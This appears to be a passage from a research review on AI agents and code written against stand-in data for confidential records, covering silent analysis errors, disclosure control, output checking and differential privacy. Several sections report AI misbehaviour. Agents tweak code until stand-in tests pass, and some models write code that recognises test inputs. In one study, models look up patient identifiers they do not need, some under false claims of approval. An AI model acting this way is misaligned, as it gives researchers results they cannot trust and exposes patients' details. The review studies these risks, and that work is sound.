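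Regression is difficult because the added noise has to protect people's privacy without ruining the estimate or its confidence interval. Bowen, Snoke and colleagues, in *The Case for Researching Applied Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, report that the regression methods they tested performed poorly. Some produced intervals so wide that a researcher could conclude almost nothing, while others understated the uncertainty and led to wrong conclusions. Methods for averages and percentiles worked well. They found almost no research on how to add noise to methods that follow people over time.

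The automated server therefore has similar gaps to the Synthetic Beta. Averages, medians and simple tables are the easiest results to validate automatically, and a good synthetic file is also most likely to get them right. Researchers most need validation when they merge outside data or follow people over time. The prototype was not ready for either, though the more than 1,000 economists who answered a survey by the Urban team wanted both.

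Error messages are another difficulty because they can reveal sensitive values. A staff member can explain the problem without repeating the value that caused it, but an automatic system needs a rule for what to show. Mendonca and colleagues listed this among the unsolved problems.

The team tested the prototype itself on public data that stood in for the confidential records, so the tests can show whether researchers understand the interface, but not how often their code would fail on real tax returns. Tyagi (2024), in *Communicating Quality While Building a Privacy-Preserving Validation Server*, wrote that the team planned to work on a third version until 2029. The team also planned to install the prototype in a secure test environment for the National Secure Data Service, a federal project to widen access to government data. A July overview from the National Secure Data Service (2026)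 still described the service as "coming soon".

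## AI agents that write analyses without seeing the data

Users of the Census Bureau's service write their own programs, but in several designs from 2026 an AI model writes them without seeing the records. Dahl describes one such system in detail and includes a log of every step the model tried.

### A procedure built on an empty database

Dahl's system gives a language model three jobs. First, it talks with the user to turn a request into a precise written task, with inputs, such as a start date, that the user can change later. Second, it works out how to carry out the task by calling tools on an empty database. Third, it makes small edits to a finished procedure. Ordinary software, which Dahl calls the host, controls which database each tool call can reach.

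The tools run queries, rearrange tables and write files. A call can refer to an earlier result, such as "the table from step 3", so the model doesn't have to copy values. When a call fails, the model reads the error message and tries something else. Once it has a complete solution, it selects the tables or files that answer the task.

The host then freezes the procedure, which means that it saves only the calls that those outputs need. If R is the set of calls that produced the selected outputs, the host keeps the set K:

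$$K = R \cup \mathrm{ancestors}(R)$$

The host keeps only the outputs and the earlier calls whose results went into them, directly or through other calls. It puts these calls in a fixed order, then repeats them in that order on the private data, without using a model.

Dahl tried the system on a personal collection of chess games, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. One request was for a dataset of Dahl's fast games as Black from 2024 and 2025. Each row had to include the result, the time, the first ten moves (five by each player), a computer evaluation of the resulting position, and the opponent's rating and pseudonym.

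The model made 14 calls on the empty database. Two failed because a tool rejected the names of temporary tables, and one failed because it referenced a column that did not exist. A fourth succeeded, but the model later used a different version. Freezing removed these four calls and kept the other ten.

On the real games, the ten calls produced 3,064 rows and 15 columns, but the moves had stray quotation marks around them, so a knight move appeared as "Nc3" instead of Nc3. Testing on the empty database could not have exposed this, because no query on it returned a move. The query extracted the moves from JSON, a format that puts text in quotation marks, and the marks probably remained because some database programs do not remove them.

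Dahl asked the model to remove the marks. It added a trimming command to only one of the ten calls, and the next run again produced 3,064 rows. Without further help from the model, Dahl then ran the procedure with a later start date and four moves instead of ten, which produced 1,158 rows.

The empty database also gave the model little information about data types. In the log, all nine columns of the first extracted table have the type "null", presumably because there were no values to infer a type from. A later step that treated text as numbers could run on such a table without an error.

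The other application took just three calls to count wins, draws and losses in 745 games that reached an ending with only kings and pawns. The two applications show that a current model can build a working procedure from the layout of a database, and that a small correction can leave the rest intact. Dahl acknowledges that they do not show how often the approach would succeed. Both requests came from one person who knew the data well, and no other system attempted them. The model also had tools for searching positions and running a chess engine, but neither finished procedure used them.

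Dahl could also look at the results, and a preview of five rows was enough to reveal the quotation marks. OpenSAFELY's researchers could not have viewed such rows. A wrong average would have been harder to notice than the quotation marks.

### Designs that use column descriptions or stand-in data

In the system that Pawlak and colleagues describe, the model cannot test its code on any database, even an empty one. It receives the user's request and a description of the columns, and it returns a complete program. The program's first run is on the real data. By default, the software sends syntax errors back to the model for one more attempt, but it sends back messages from the run only if the application allows it.

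In the main example, the user asks which five species caused the most costly collisions with aircraft. The program lists the two columns it needs, species and total cost, and the software checks any later file only for those two column names.

A change of units passes this check because the software compares only column names. In the original file, Canada geese rank first at $15.4 million. If the same file gave costs in thousands, the program would still find both columns and would print 15,400 for the geese. All the totals would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking would still be right and the table might look credible. If the user combined the original file with a later one in thousands, the later collisions would add very little to the totals, and even the ranking could be wrong.

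Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the software could keep the description of the original file and compare it with a description of each new file. The highest cost in the original file is $7,043,545. If a new file recorded costs in thousands of dollars, that figure would appear as about 7,044, and comparing the ranges could produce a warning. The comparison would not detect a status code that kept the same values but changed its meaning. Pawlak and colleagues have not yet evaluated the idea.

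Pawlak and colleagues call their benchmark results indicative only. The benchmark is small, with three tasks, three runs of each task and one public table of disasters with 803 rows. Qwen3 8B, running on a laptop, passed all nine runs, as did Gemini 3 Flash on its low thinking setting. Gemini 3 Flash on its default setting passed eight, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash passed six.

The tests were also easy to pass. For the first task, the program's figures had to add up to within 0.5% of the true total. For the second, it had to fit a trend, but any finite slope within set limits passed, even a wrong one. The third required only a complete program that ran after a follow-up request.

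The table came from a popular public collection, so it may have been in the models' training data. *SleuthBench* (2026), a test of how well models analyse tables, plants its own patterns in each table to keep models from relying on memorised facts about a well-known dataset instead of doing the analysis.

*The Model Writes, the Data Stay* (2026), a technical proposal by Müller, Shamas and three colleagues at LMU Munich, describes an architecture that would let a model develop code with stand-in data, and a plan for evaluating it. According to Dahl's summary, the model would use approved descriptions and sanitised feedback from the stand-in data, and the code would then run on the protected records.

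The proposal concerns the group's trusted research environment, TRACE, where researchers choose variables from a catalogue, apply for access and work on the approved records in a sealed remote desktop. Müller, Shamas and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Free and Open-Source Trusted Research Environment*, report that delivering data from one cohort used to take five people about 40 minutes and now takes two people less than two minutes. The catalogue entries for the cohort's more than 2,400 variables could supply much of the description a model needs. If the model's code failed, a researcher with access could look at the real records to find out why, which the model could not do.

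### A join that counts some patients three times

Dahl warns in particular about a silent error in which a join (a step that matches rows from two tables) returns an empty table with the right columns on the empty database but multiplies rows on the real one. In the chess dataset, the query matches each game to the position after exactly ten moves, which gives one row per game. Without that condition, the 3,064 games would have produced at least 30,640 rows, but on the empty database the query returns no rows with or without it.

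In a hospital the same mistake could change a death rate. Suppose an analyst wants the mortality of patients who had an admission during a study. One table has a row per patient, with a column for whether the patient died, and another has a row per admission:

```python
study = patients.merge(admissions, on="patient_id")
print(study["died"].mean())
```

The merge removes patients who had no admission, as intended. But a patient with three admissions now has three rows, and the average counts that patient three times.

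| Patients | Number | Deaths | Rows after the join | Rows marked as deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One admission | 800 | 80 (10%) | 800 | 80 |
| Three admissions | 200 | 60 (30%) | 600 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 1,400 | 260 |

True mortality is 140 out of 1,000, or 14.0%. The script divides 260 by 1,400 and prints 18.6%, which is a believable figure for hospital patients. If every patient in the stand-in data has one admission, the join produces 1,000 rows and the script prints the correct rate for the stand-in.

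The size of the error depends on how closely admissions and deaths are related. If n is a patient's number of admissions and d is 1 for a patient who died and 0 for one who survived, then:

$$\text{rate after join} = \text{true rate} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n, d)}{\bar{n}}$$

Here the covariance is 0.064 and the average number of admissions is 1.4, so the join adds about 4.6 percentage points. More varied dummy data may not expose the error. Even if some patients have three admissions, the covariance is close to zero when deaths are assigned at random, so the joined table gives nearly the right mortality and only the extra rows would reveal the problem.

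One solution is to use the admissions table only to select patients:

```python
admitted = patients["patient_id"].isin(admissions["patient_id"])
print(patients.loc[admitted, "died"].mean())
```

This prints 14.0% on the real data. If an analysis needs the join and expects one admission per patient, adding `validate="one_to_one"` to the merge makes pandas crash on a repeated patient number instead of silently producing a wrong result.

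Dahl recommends small public test cases with known answers. Two invented patients are enough here, one who survived after a single admission and one who died after three. The correct mortality is 50%, but the faulty script prints 75%. The test can expose this error only if its author thinks to give a patient more than one admission.

### Repairing code until the stand-in passes

A person could write the same faulty join. But an agent can try many repairs in a few minutes and stop at the first version that runs, so the stand-in data may influence its code more. Suppose one row of the stand-in has an unreadable date and the script stops there. A quick repair is to have pandas replace unreadable dates with blanks:

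```python
stays["admitted"] = pd.to_datetime(stays["admitted"], errors="coerce")
```

The script now passes and loses one date. But if a real hospital writes dates in a different format, pandas may blank every date from that hospital, and a later date filter would then drop all of that hospital's patients. Without the repair, the script would probably have stopped and alerted the analyst. An agent could also loosen a correct diagnosis filter because the filter matched none of the dummy patients, whose clinical codes are random.

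These examples are inferences about what an agent might do. The closest measurement comes from electrical engineering. *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation* (Wu, Wang and Fan, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,000 power-grid simulation tasks. A program passed if it ran and returned the right number, and the models had up to three rounds to repair each program.

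Wu and colleagues compared plain repair with a fuller method that supplied relevant documentation in advance and chose a fix for each kind of failure. Among cases where both methods produced the right number, engineering review confirmed that the program had done the requested analysis in 88% with the fuller method and 66% with plain repair.

A program can do the wrong analysis and still return the right number if the correct analysis would give the same number on the test case. For example, an engineer might ask for the highest voltage with a particular power line out of service. If that line makes no difference to the highest voltage in the test grid, a program that doesn't disconnect it still passes. The faulty join passes for the same reason when every patient in the stand-in data has only one admission. The grid tasks did not use confidential records, so the 66% does not measure how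 often code written on stand-in data would be wrong.

Pawlak and colleagues saw a related problem in a project on bank statements. A model received one sample statement from a bank and wrote a program to extract the investments from later ones. The instructions were to recognise investments by the structure of the page, but a smaller model repeatedly used words in the row labels instead. A rule that skips any row with "total" in its label may work perfectly on the sample but would also skip an investment in the oil company TotalEnergies.

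To catch such errors, a person on the project compares the sum of each account's extracted investments with the total printed on the statement. This can reveal a missing investment even if nobody anticipated the cause. It works because the bank supplied the total independently, but most medical research questions have no independent answer to check against.

AI models also sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for example by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Such code would pass a test on stand-in data but could not be trusted on the real records.

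### Learning from a run the agent cannot see

If the code fails on the private data, an agent in Dahl's system cannot repair it by itself, as it can with errors on the stand-in data. The error goes to the local user, who has to find the cause or describe the problem to the model, and the description may disclose something about the records. If the error is silent, the user has no error message to work from.

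The bank project also suggests that a model may give too little weight to the user's account. With each new request, the software sent the model a summary of what the previous program had extracted from the sample. When the summary described the extraction as complete but the user had found a fault, the model tended to rely on the summary. Pawlak and colleagues now limit the summary to what the program extracted and leave out any claim about whether it is correct. A passing run on stand-in data could mislead a model in the same way when a user reports that the real results look wrong, though nobody in the project tested this.

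### Errors that agents make with the data in front of them

Agents also make mistakes when they can see the data. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, took 53 clean tables and planted five kinds of flaw in them:

- missing values
- placeholder codes such as 9999
- extreme values
- inconsistent formats
- contradictions, such as an end time before the start time

Each flaw affected at most a tenth of the rows but always made a straightforward calculation wrong or impossible. When it could run code, OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its performance fell by 59% on the flawed ones. Contradictions between columns were especially difficult.

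o4-mini dates from 2025, and current models are probably much better at this. But the flaws in the test were in the table o4-mini was analysing, an advantage that an agent working on stand-in data would lack. If the stand-in contains no 9999, the agent has to guess that the real table might contain one.

In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that can run on a personal computer, so that the data never have to leave it. The agents prepared real survey data from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. They had to create 102 variables, such as income and body mass index, and Nixon and colleagues compared the results with those of experienced researchers. One model could not use the agent software and produced nothing.

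| Model | Variables produced | Correct among those produced | Tasks entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 73.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 98.0% | 79.3% | 60.0% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 97.1% | 76.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 98.0% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.7% | 62.9% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 38.3% |

The models produced similar numbers of variables but differed greatly in how many were correct. A check only that the columns existed would have passed almost all of them. In an article for DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, the team explains that the smaller models were much more likely to make silent errors. The agents worked on the real data, so differences between synthetic and real data did not cause these errors.

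The scoring could be too lenient or too strict. A column of categories counted as correct if 95% of its cells matched, so it could still be wrong for one person in twenty. An agent could also fail for choosing a different but reasonable code for missing answers. The prompts gave the researchers' rules in detail to limit such failures.

The team also found that agents failed more often on tasks with many variables or complicated descriptions. This could be a problem for systems that rely on descriptions alone, since a medical cohort can have thousands of columns, compared with 14 in the bird-strike table.

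In other tests, early mistakes made later results wrong. In one case in *DAComp* (2025), an agent left two required sources out of its plan and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. The remaining records were a biased sample, so all the later results were invalid. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) attributes 8.7% of errors to steps that used the output of a flawed earlier step. The logic of these later steps was usually correct, so a reviewer who read only those steps would usually find nothing wrong.

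Some apparent agent failures are caused by errors in the benchmark. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) re-examined 660 columns from a data-engineering benchmark where an agent's output had not matched the expected answer. Benchmark errors caused 33% of these mismatches, most often because the scoring rejected a correct result. Failure rates from a single benchmark may therefore make agents look worse than they are.

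None of these experiments took code that an agent had written using stand-in data and ran it on the real records. They show that agents can overlook flaws and produce plausible wrong results, but they don't measure how much worse the errors become when the agent can't see the data.

### More code and perhaps more checks

Agents can also produce more code than anyone is likely to read. Pawlak and colleagues cite a count of one developer's agent sessions over eight months, in which the agents wrote about 350,000 lines that ran once and were never saved. These lines were about a quarter of the agents' output, which implies a total of about 1.4 million lines, or nearly 6,000 a day. Much of this code was probably routine, but a reviewer would have to search through it to find one faulty join.

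Some of that extra code could be checks, and there is partial evidence that agents do more checking than people. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task 20 times. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams.

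Trying many models can show whether a result depends on one arbitrary choice. Claude Code tried more models than the people did, and Codex tried about as many. But Alizadeh and colleagues counted only alternative models, not tests for repeated patients or impossible dates. An agent could estimate all 53 models on the same wrongly joined table and get results that are consistent but wrong.

Even with the extra models, Claude Code's conclusions depended on the prompt. When it was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, although the estimates hardly changed.

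The agents also had trouble with missing data when they tried to reproduce an earlier study of the same question. One income variable used 999,996 to mean "no answer", and the published article did not explain how it handled that value. Different runs handled this and three other undocumented choices differently, and the number of people in the analysis varied by up to about 1,000. Both agents reproduced the estimates exactly when given the original code, so better documentation would probably have helped more than a better agent.

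AI can also check code that people have written. CodeBot, a prototype that Jamie Cummins worked on during a stay at the Bennett Institute, looks for differences between a published article and its analysis code. Cummins reports that it performed well on OpenSAFELY projects, and a four-year grant will fund further development from 2027. It could flag an article that mentions 1,000 patients when the code counts admissions, but it is less likely to help when the article repeats the code's mistake.

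An agent can write a test for repeated patients in seconds, so there is little reason to leave it out. The test must also run on the private data, because it may pass on the stand-in and still fail on the real data. Pawlak and colleagues suggest asking the model to write its assumptions about units, ranges and categories into the program as checks.

In Dahl's system, freezing could remove such a check. Suppose the model counts repeated patients in a separate call and finds none because the database is empty. No selected output depends on that call, so the host discards it with the failed attempts. The chess procedure kept its row count only because Dahl had asked to see one. The user could keep the check by asking for the count as an output, or the model could build the check into a query that the result depends on.

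## Results that are safe on artificial data and reveal people on real data

Correct code may print nothing worrying on stand-in data but reveal something about a patient when it runs on real records. Stand-in data usually lack the tiny groups, extreme values and rare categories that identify people.

### Small groups, extreme values and rare categories

Suppose a script counts the patients who took a certain cancer drug, by age group, and works out what share of each group relapsed:

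```python
groups = treated.groupby("age_group")
print(groups.size())
print(groups["relapsed"].mean())
```

In the synthetic data, the smallest group is the under-40s, with 40 patients, and the script prints ordinary statistics. In the real data, only one patient was under 40. The relapse rate for that group is therefore either 0% or 100%, and a colleague who knows that this patient took the drug learns whether the cancer came back. The count of 1 shows that every other figure for the group describes one person, although the count alone does not reveal whether that person relapsed.

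A minimum or maximum usually belongs to one person, however large the group is. A script that printed the longest stay in the American intensive care data would have been harmless on the synthetic version, but on the real data it would have printed one child's stay of 73.3 days. A nurse or neighbour might well recognise the child from that number.

Some categories exist only in the real data. *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows* (Komenda, Klimeš and colleagues, 2026) describes the stand-in data that the Czech national health institute offers for testing database queries. The data contain only the 100 most frequent groups of diagnoses and the 100 most frequent procedures. A query that lists every diagnosis would return only common conditions on the stand-in, but on the real registry it could also return a disease that only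 one person in the country has. If a script saved a graph for each diagnosis, the file names alone would show that somebody had the disease.

The Czech generator also pulls the lowest and highest values inwards, usually to the 5th and 95th percentiles, so a programmer who prints a maximum never sees an outlier that might have made them realise the result could reveal someone.

### Previews, error messages and logs

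Programmers often print the first few rows of a table to check that it loaded properly:

```python
print(stays.head())
```

A line of code that displays five invented patients from the stand-in data will display five real patients when it runs on the real table. The line doesn't affect the results, so it is easy to leave in by accident.

An error message can print a value that the programmer never asked to see. Suppose a script converts ages to whole numbers, and a clerk has typed a note into one real record. Python may stop with a message like this:

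```text
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: '97 (Mrs Ellis, bed 4)'
```

The stand-in contains only cleanly formatted ages, so this message never appears during testing. A reader of the code would see an ordinary conversion and might not realize that it can print data.

OpenSAFELY's rules on logs deal mainly with row previews. It limits how much of a log users can see because, in rare cases, someone might print a few patients' rows while debugging (*Truncated viewing of log files*, 2025). The rows would have no names attached, and only approved users could see them. But the limit does little to hide error messages, which are usually in the visible part. OpenSAFELY also releases logs from the secure environment only in exceptional circumstances, partly because they are hard to check.

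### Applying the cancer registry's masking rules

England's cancer registry applies fixed masking rules before it releases results from code written on Simulacrum. Kafatos and colleagues list two versions. For interim results, analysts replace counts of 1 to 9 with a star, round larger counts to the nearest 10 and round percentages to the nearest 5. For final results, they hide only counts of 1 to 5. In both versions, they report the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the minimum and maximum.

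Here are the rules applied to the counts from the cancer drug example:

| Age group | Stand-in | Real data | Interim release | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 | 1 | * | * |
| 40–59 | 110 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 60–79 | 180 | 187 | 190 | 187 |
| 80 and over | 70 | 8 | * | 8 |
| Total | 400 | 260 | 260 | 260 |

The interim version protects the youngest patient well. Because of the rounding, the two hidden counts could each be anything from 1 to 9. In the final version, anyone can find the hidden count by subtracting the three visible counts from the total: 260 − 187 − 64 − 8 = 1. To prevent this, the analyst would have to hide a second count or leave out the total.

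Percentages can also reveal a hidden count. If the final table says that 0.4% of the 260 patients were under 40, the hidden count must be 1. The relapse rate then reveals that the patient relapsed, because 100% rounded to the nearest 5% is still 100%, and neither version of the rules, read literally, hides it. A sensible analyst would blank the whole row. The registry's analysts also review the results, and an official responsible for patient confidentiality has to approve them.

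IQVIA's programmers wrote the masking into the analysis code, and Kafatos and colleagues say this helped speed up releases. But masking code needs testing too, and if every count in the stand-in data is 40 or more, the line that hides small numbers never takes effect. A programmer who wrote `< 5` instead of `<= 5` would see the same output, and the mistake would matter only when a real group had exactly five patients.

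Other data holders set different limits. OpenSAFELY hides counts of 7 or fewer and rounds the rest. UK LLC, which links data from long-running British studies, rejects any output with a count below 10, including zero, according to its *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*. The count of eight patients aged 80 and over would therefore appear in the registry's final table, but UK LLC would reject a table that included it.

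### What fixed thresholds miss

Comparing two releases can reveal one person's outcome even when every count in them is large. Suppose the first run shows that 20 of the 64 patients aged 40 to 59 relapsed. A colleague then asks the researcher to leave out private patients, and the second run shows 19 of 63. Subtracting one result from the other reveals that the only private patient in the group relapsed. On the stand-in data, the same change might remove 25 patients and reveal nothing about any of them.

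The registry's interim rounding would hide this difference, because both runs would report 20 out of 60. But rounding does not always work. If the number of relapses fell from 25 to 24, the rounded figure would fall from 30 to 20, and someone who knew that the change had removed only one patient would know that this patient had relapsed. The final rules do not round, so two final releases would show the exact difference.

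Large groups can also reveal something about everyone in them. If all 12 residents of a care home tested positive for an infection, a table showing 12 positives would pass every threshold mentioned so far, but anyone who saw it and knew a resident would learn that person's result. Dummy data with random test results would probably show a mixture of positives and negatives. Safe Researcher Training (2025), a course for people who use confidential data, calls this kind of leak class disclosure and lists it with low counts and differencing as the three things to check in any frequency table. OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control* likewise warns researchers to be careful with statements that are true of a whole group.

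A zero can have the same effect, since a table showing that nobody in a village earned more than a certain amount reveals something about every resident. Other zeros are harmless, such as the number of cancers of an organ among people born without it, an example given by Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022) in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*. A fixed rule either hides both kinds of zero or releases both.

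A total or average can also reveal one person's amount when that person accounts for most of it. Suppose 19 patients each cost a hospital £1,000 and a twentieth cost £2 million. The total is £2,019,000, which is within 1% of the twentieth patient's cost. A dominance rule catches this by checking how much of the total comes from the largest contributors. In the version Preen and colleagues use, the top two may not account for more than 90%, and here they account for 99%. If the stand-in data had no such extreme cost, its total would pass.

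Replacing the maximum with the 95th percentile can still reveal one patient's value. By one common definition, the 95th percentile is the smallest value in the group with at least 95% of the group at or below it. In a group of fewer than 20 patients, that is the maximum.

### Patient records inside ordinary-looking files

Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, describe three cases in which, unlike in the earlier examples, someone reading the results could not see the disclosive number. All three came from PIONEER, a research environment for acute hospital care in Birmingham. Staff removed the patient data before release, and the team then recreated each case with invented patients so that others could study it.

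In the first case, a researcher asked permission to export figures on how well an AI model performed. The researcher had saved them with Python's "pickle" module, which writes objects from memory to a file. The file also contained the table of patients used to train the model.

The second file held several models and their scores. One was a support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients by finding a boundary between them. To do this, it keeps some of the training records, called support vectors, as part of the model. The researcher had standardised the values, so an age appeared as its distance from the average in standard deviations, z. But the researcher had also asked to release the averages and standard deviations, which are enough to reverse the calculation:

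$$x = \text{average} + z \times \text{standard deviation}$$

If the average age was 60 and the standard deviation was 15, a stored standardized age of 2.4 would belong to a patient aged 96.

The third case was a report in web page format. The software that made it had embedded whole Excel files in the page as long strings of letters and numbers. These files contained unsuppressed counts, some equal to one, which a checker who looked only at the visible page could easily miss.

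The same scripts would have produced files with the same structure on stand-in data, but the records hidden in them would have been invented. The software gave no warning in any of the cases. Unusually large files sometimes prompted a closer look, but the support vector machine file was small. Baragilly and colleagues recommend releasing simple text files where possible, since checkers can read everything in them. They chose the cases to show how such leaks happen, so the study gives no estimate of how common they are.

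Some researchers need to release a trained model, which cannot be reduced to a table of counts. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) presents SACRO-ML, a package that runs test attacks on a model to check whether someone could work out whose records it was trained on.

### How output checkers work

OpenSAFELY assigns two trained checkers to each request to release results. They work independently and, like the researchers, cannot open the patient records. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that the service received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and that the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40. The median request contained five files, and checkers answered 91% of requests within seven days.

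Reviewers also timed themselves on 75 requests. About 55% took under 10 minutes and about 95% under 30, but the few that took 30 to 40 minutes accounted for just over 30% of the total time. The Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025) reports that most checks still take under half an hour.

OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* explains why checkers turn outputs down:

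| Problem | Approximate share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | 30% |
| Too little explanation of the output | 25% |
| Small counts not properly hidden | 20% |
| Underlying data not supplied | 10% |
| File type not allowed | 10% |

About half of rejections are for faults in rounding or hiding numbers. A common fault is to round the counts but calculate the percentages from the exact counts. Another is to describe one method of hiding small counts and apply a different one. Dummy data are a poor test of rounding and hiding. With OpenSAFELY's default of ten patients, nearly every count in a table is small enough to hide, so the researcher can hardly see what the code does to a table of mostly large counts.

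Asking for an explanation helps checkers catch differencing, because researchers have to say how a new output differs from one the checkers have already reviewed. Checkers also ask for the counts behind averages and graphs, which would let them spot the patient under 40 in the drug example.

These figures show what checkers noticed. They aren't error rates, because they leave out the disclosive results that checkers approved. In *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, a 2022 interview study, 15 of 22 participants knew of no gaps in their export checks. Others mentioned human error and the difficulty of finding reviewers who understood every type of file. Planting known disclosive results among genuine requests and counting how many the checkers caught would give a better measure.

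### Software that helps the checkers

Preen and colleagues describe a toolkit called SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs). Its central package, ACRO, works alongside ordinary analysis commands. For example, a researcher who writes `acro.crosstab` instead of `pandas.crosstab` gets the usual table with a report on which cells may reveal information about individuals. By default, the package flags groups of fewer than ten and totals that one or two people dominate, and it does not allow a minimum or maximum for a subgroup. For regressions, it checks that there are at least ten more observations than estimated coefficients.

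The tests run on whatever data the script is using, so the drug table from the same script would pass on the stand-in and fail on the real records. ACRO would flag both the 1 and the 8. It can also hide them and recalculate the total from the remaining groups, which gives 251, so subtraction no longer reveals the hidden counts.

But if an earlier table had given the total as 260, a reader could work out that the two hidden groups contain nine patients between them. ACRO does not compare tables with each other, so a person still has to look for such differences. Preen and colleagues stress that a "pass" means only that an output has met a minimum set of checks. Researchers can also add files that ACRO cannot assess, which it marks for a human checker.

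There is little published evidence of how accurate the software is. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a report from the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland, which ran the software on past projects and found it as accurate as a human checker. The report does not give the number of outputs checked or the mistakes made by the software or the checker. The software could also have matched the human checkers by missing the same problems they missed.

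The checking software's own tests also did not fully reflect real use. Green says in *Testing SACRO in the wild* that the team had developed the software with controlled examples and known configurations. When researchers used it, it sometimes failed with older versions of their statistics software, and it could not interpret a Stata command they used.

Two larger trials could provide better evidence, but the papers describing them give no results. DARE UK's *SOAR* describes a 14-month project, begun in March 2025, that compared the software with manual checking at ONS, where two people check every output. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* outlines a similar trial that was due to finish in October 2026.

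### Medical agents that read identifiers without showing them

Checking outputs works only if the danger is in the outputs. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, examined a case where the danger may lie elsewhere. They gave five AI models tools for looking up invented patients, including a tool that returned names and other identifiers. Each record contained a unique marker, so the team could tell whether an identifier a model had read also appeared in its answer.

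In tasks that did not require identifiers, three of the models looked them up in 11% to 38% of trials. In 6% to 15% of trials, a model read an identifier but its answer contained no trace of it. Claude Opus 4.8 never looked up an identifier unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 did so in about a fifth of trials when it had no instructions against doing so, but never under the two strictest policies.

Most of the trials put pressure on the model, for example with a false claim that someone had approved the access. When the user asked for the task without such pressure and the instructions included some restriction, the three weaker models looked up identifiers in about 1% of trials or fewer. Checking before each lookup whether the task needed identifiers stopped almost all the remaining unnecessary lookups.

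These rates do not apply to code that runs remotely. In the study, each lookup put a patient's details into the model's input. With remote execution, the program is fixed before the run and no model is involved. A script that loads a column of names but never prints it does not reveal the names to anyone. A data holder who wants to know what the script read can learn more from the code and the database log than from the results.

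The study is more relevant to an agent that works directly on real records inside a secure environment, or one that receives error messages and previews from a private run. In either case, a patient's details could reach the model even if every result the researcher later releases is safe.

### Differential privacy

Adding small random changes to the results can also protect against differencing. If two tables differ by one person, a reader can't trust the difference between their results because it may come from the random changes. ONS used a form of this method for the 2021 census and generally prefers it to its fixed rule for small counts.

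Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. It requires that a result be almost as likely whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Ito and colleagues give the standard definition:

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

D and D′ are any two datasets that differ in one person's record, A is the analysis including its random noise, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, swapping one person's record for another can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

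Because the definition covers every possible dataset, the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the stand-in matches the real data. Someone who has a rare disease or is the only member of a group gets the same protection as everyone else, even if the programmer didn't know that such a person existed.

Adding noise makes the results less accurate. For a single count with an ε of 1, a standard method shifts the count up or down by about one patient on average. The count of 187 patients aged 60 to 79 might become 186 or 188, which hardly matters. But the count of one patient under 40 might become 0 or 3, so the reader can't tell whether there was such a patient.

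Averages need more noise because one extreme value can change them a lot. The program must first cap each value at a limit that does not come from the real data, such as 100 days for a hospital stay. One patient can then change the total by up to 100 days, so the noise added to the total also has to average about 100 days. That noise changes the average by only about 0.01 days for 10,000 patients, but by about 2.5 days for a group of 40, which could hide a real difference between two wards.

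The guarantee also requires the data holder to keep track of every release. If a researcher could request the count of 1 a hundred times, with new noise each time, the average answer would typically be within about 0.1 of the truth. In the simplest form of accounting, the values of ε add up, so ten releases at ε = 1 bring the total to 10 and raise the limit from 2.7 to about 22,000. A data holder therefore sets a total budget, as in the Urban Institute's prototype, and an agent that reran its analysis after every small change could use it up in minutes.

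Error messages and logs count as releases too. A message that includes a patient's age releases it without added noise. Even a crash can reveal that the data contain an unusual record.

Ito and colleagues did not count some of their releases. They made their synthetic school data with an ε of 1 and a δ of 0.001, but added no noise to the validated results because they wanted these to be correct. They acknowledge that this broke the privacy guarantee, so they measured the leakage instead. For each researcher's request, they ran the code on 64 resampled datasets that included a particular pupil and 64 that did not, then tested how well someone who saw the output could tell which kind of dataset it came from.

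The added risk was moderate overall, but one researcher's results leaked much more than those of the other three, even though they contained relatively few numbers. That researcher used a method for finding causes and effects that is sensitive to outliers, so an unusual pupil could noticeably change the result. An output checker who judged the risk by the number of figures in each request would probably have focused on the wrong requests.

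## What review before the run can and cannot certify

Output checkers see results only after the code has run. Before it runs on the real data, a data holder can require the code to pass a test on stand-in data and ask someone to read it. Both checks catch many mistakes, but neither can show that the code will work correctly on the real records, however careful the programmer and reviewer are.

### Two programs that pass the same test

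The argument about test runs has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test run shows what a program does with the inputs in the test, and nothing about other inputs.
2. The real data contain conditions that the stand-in data lack.
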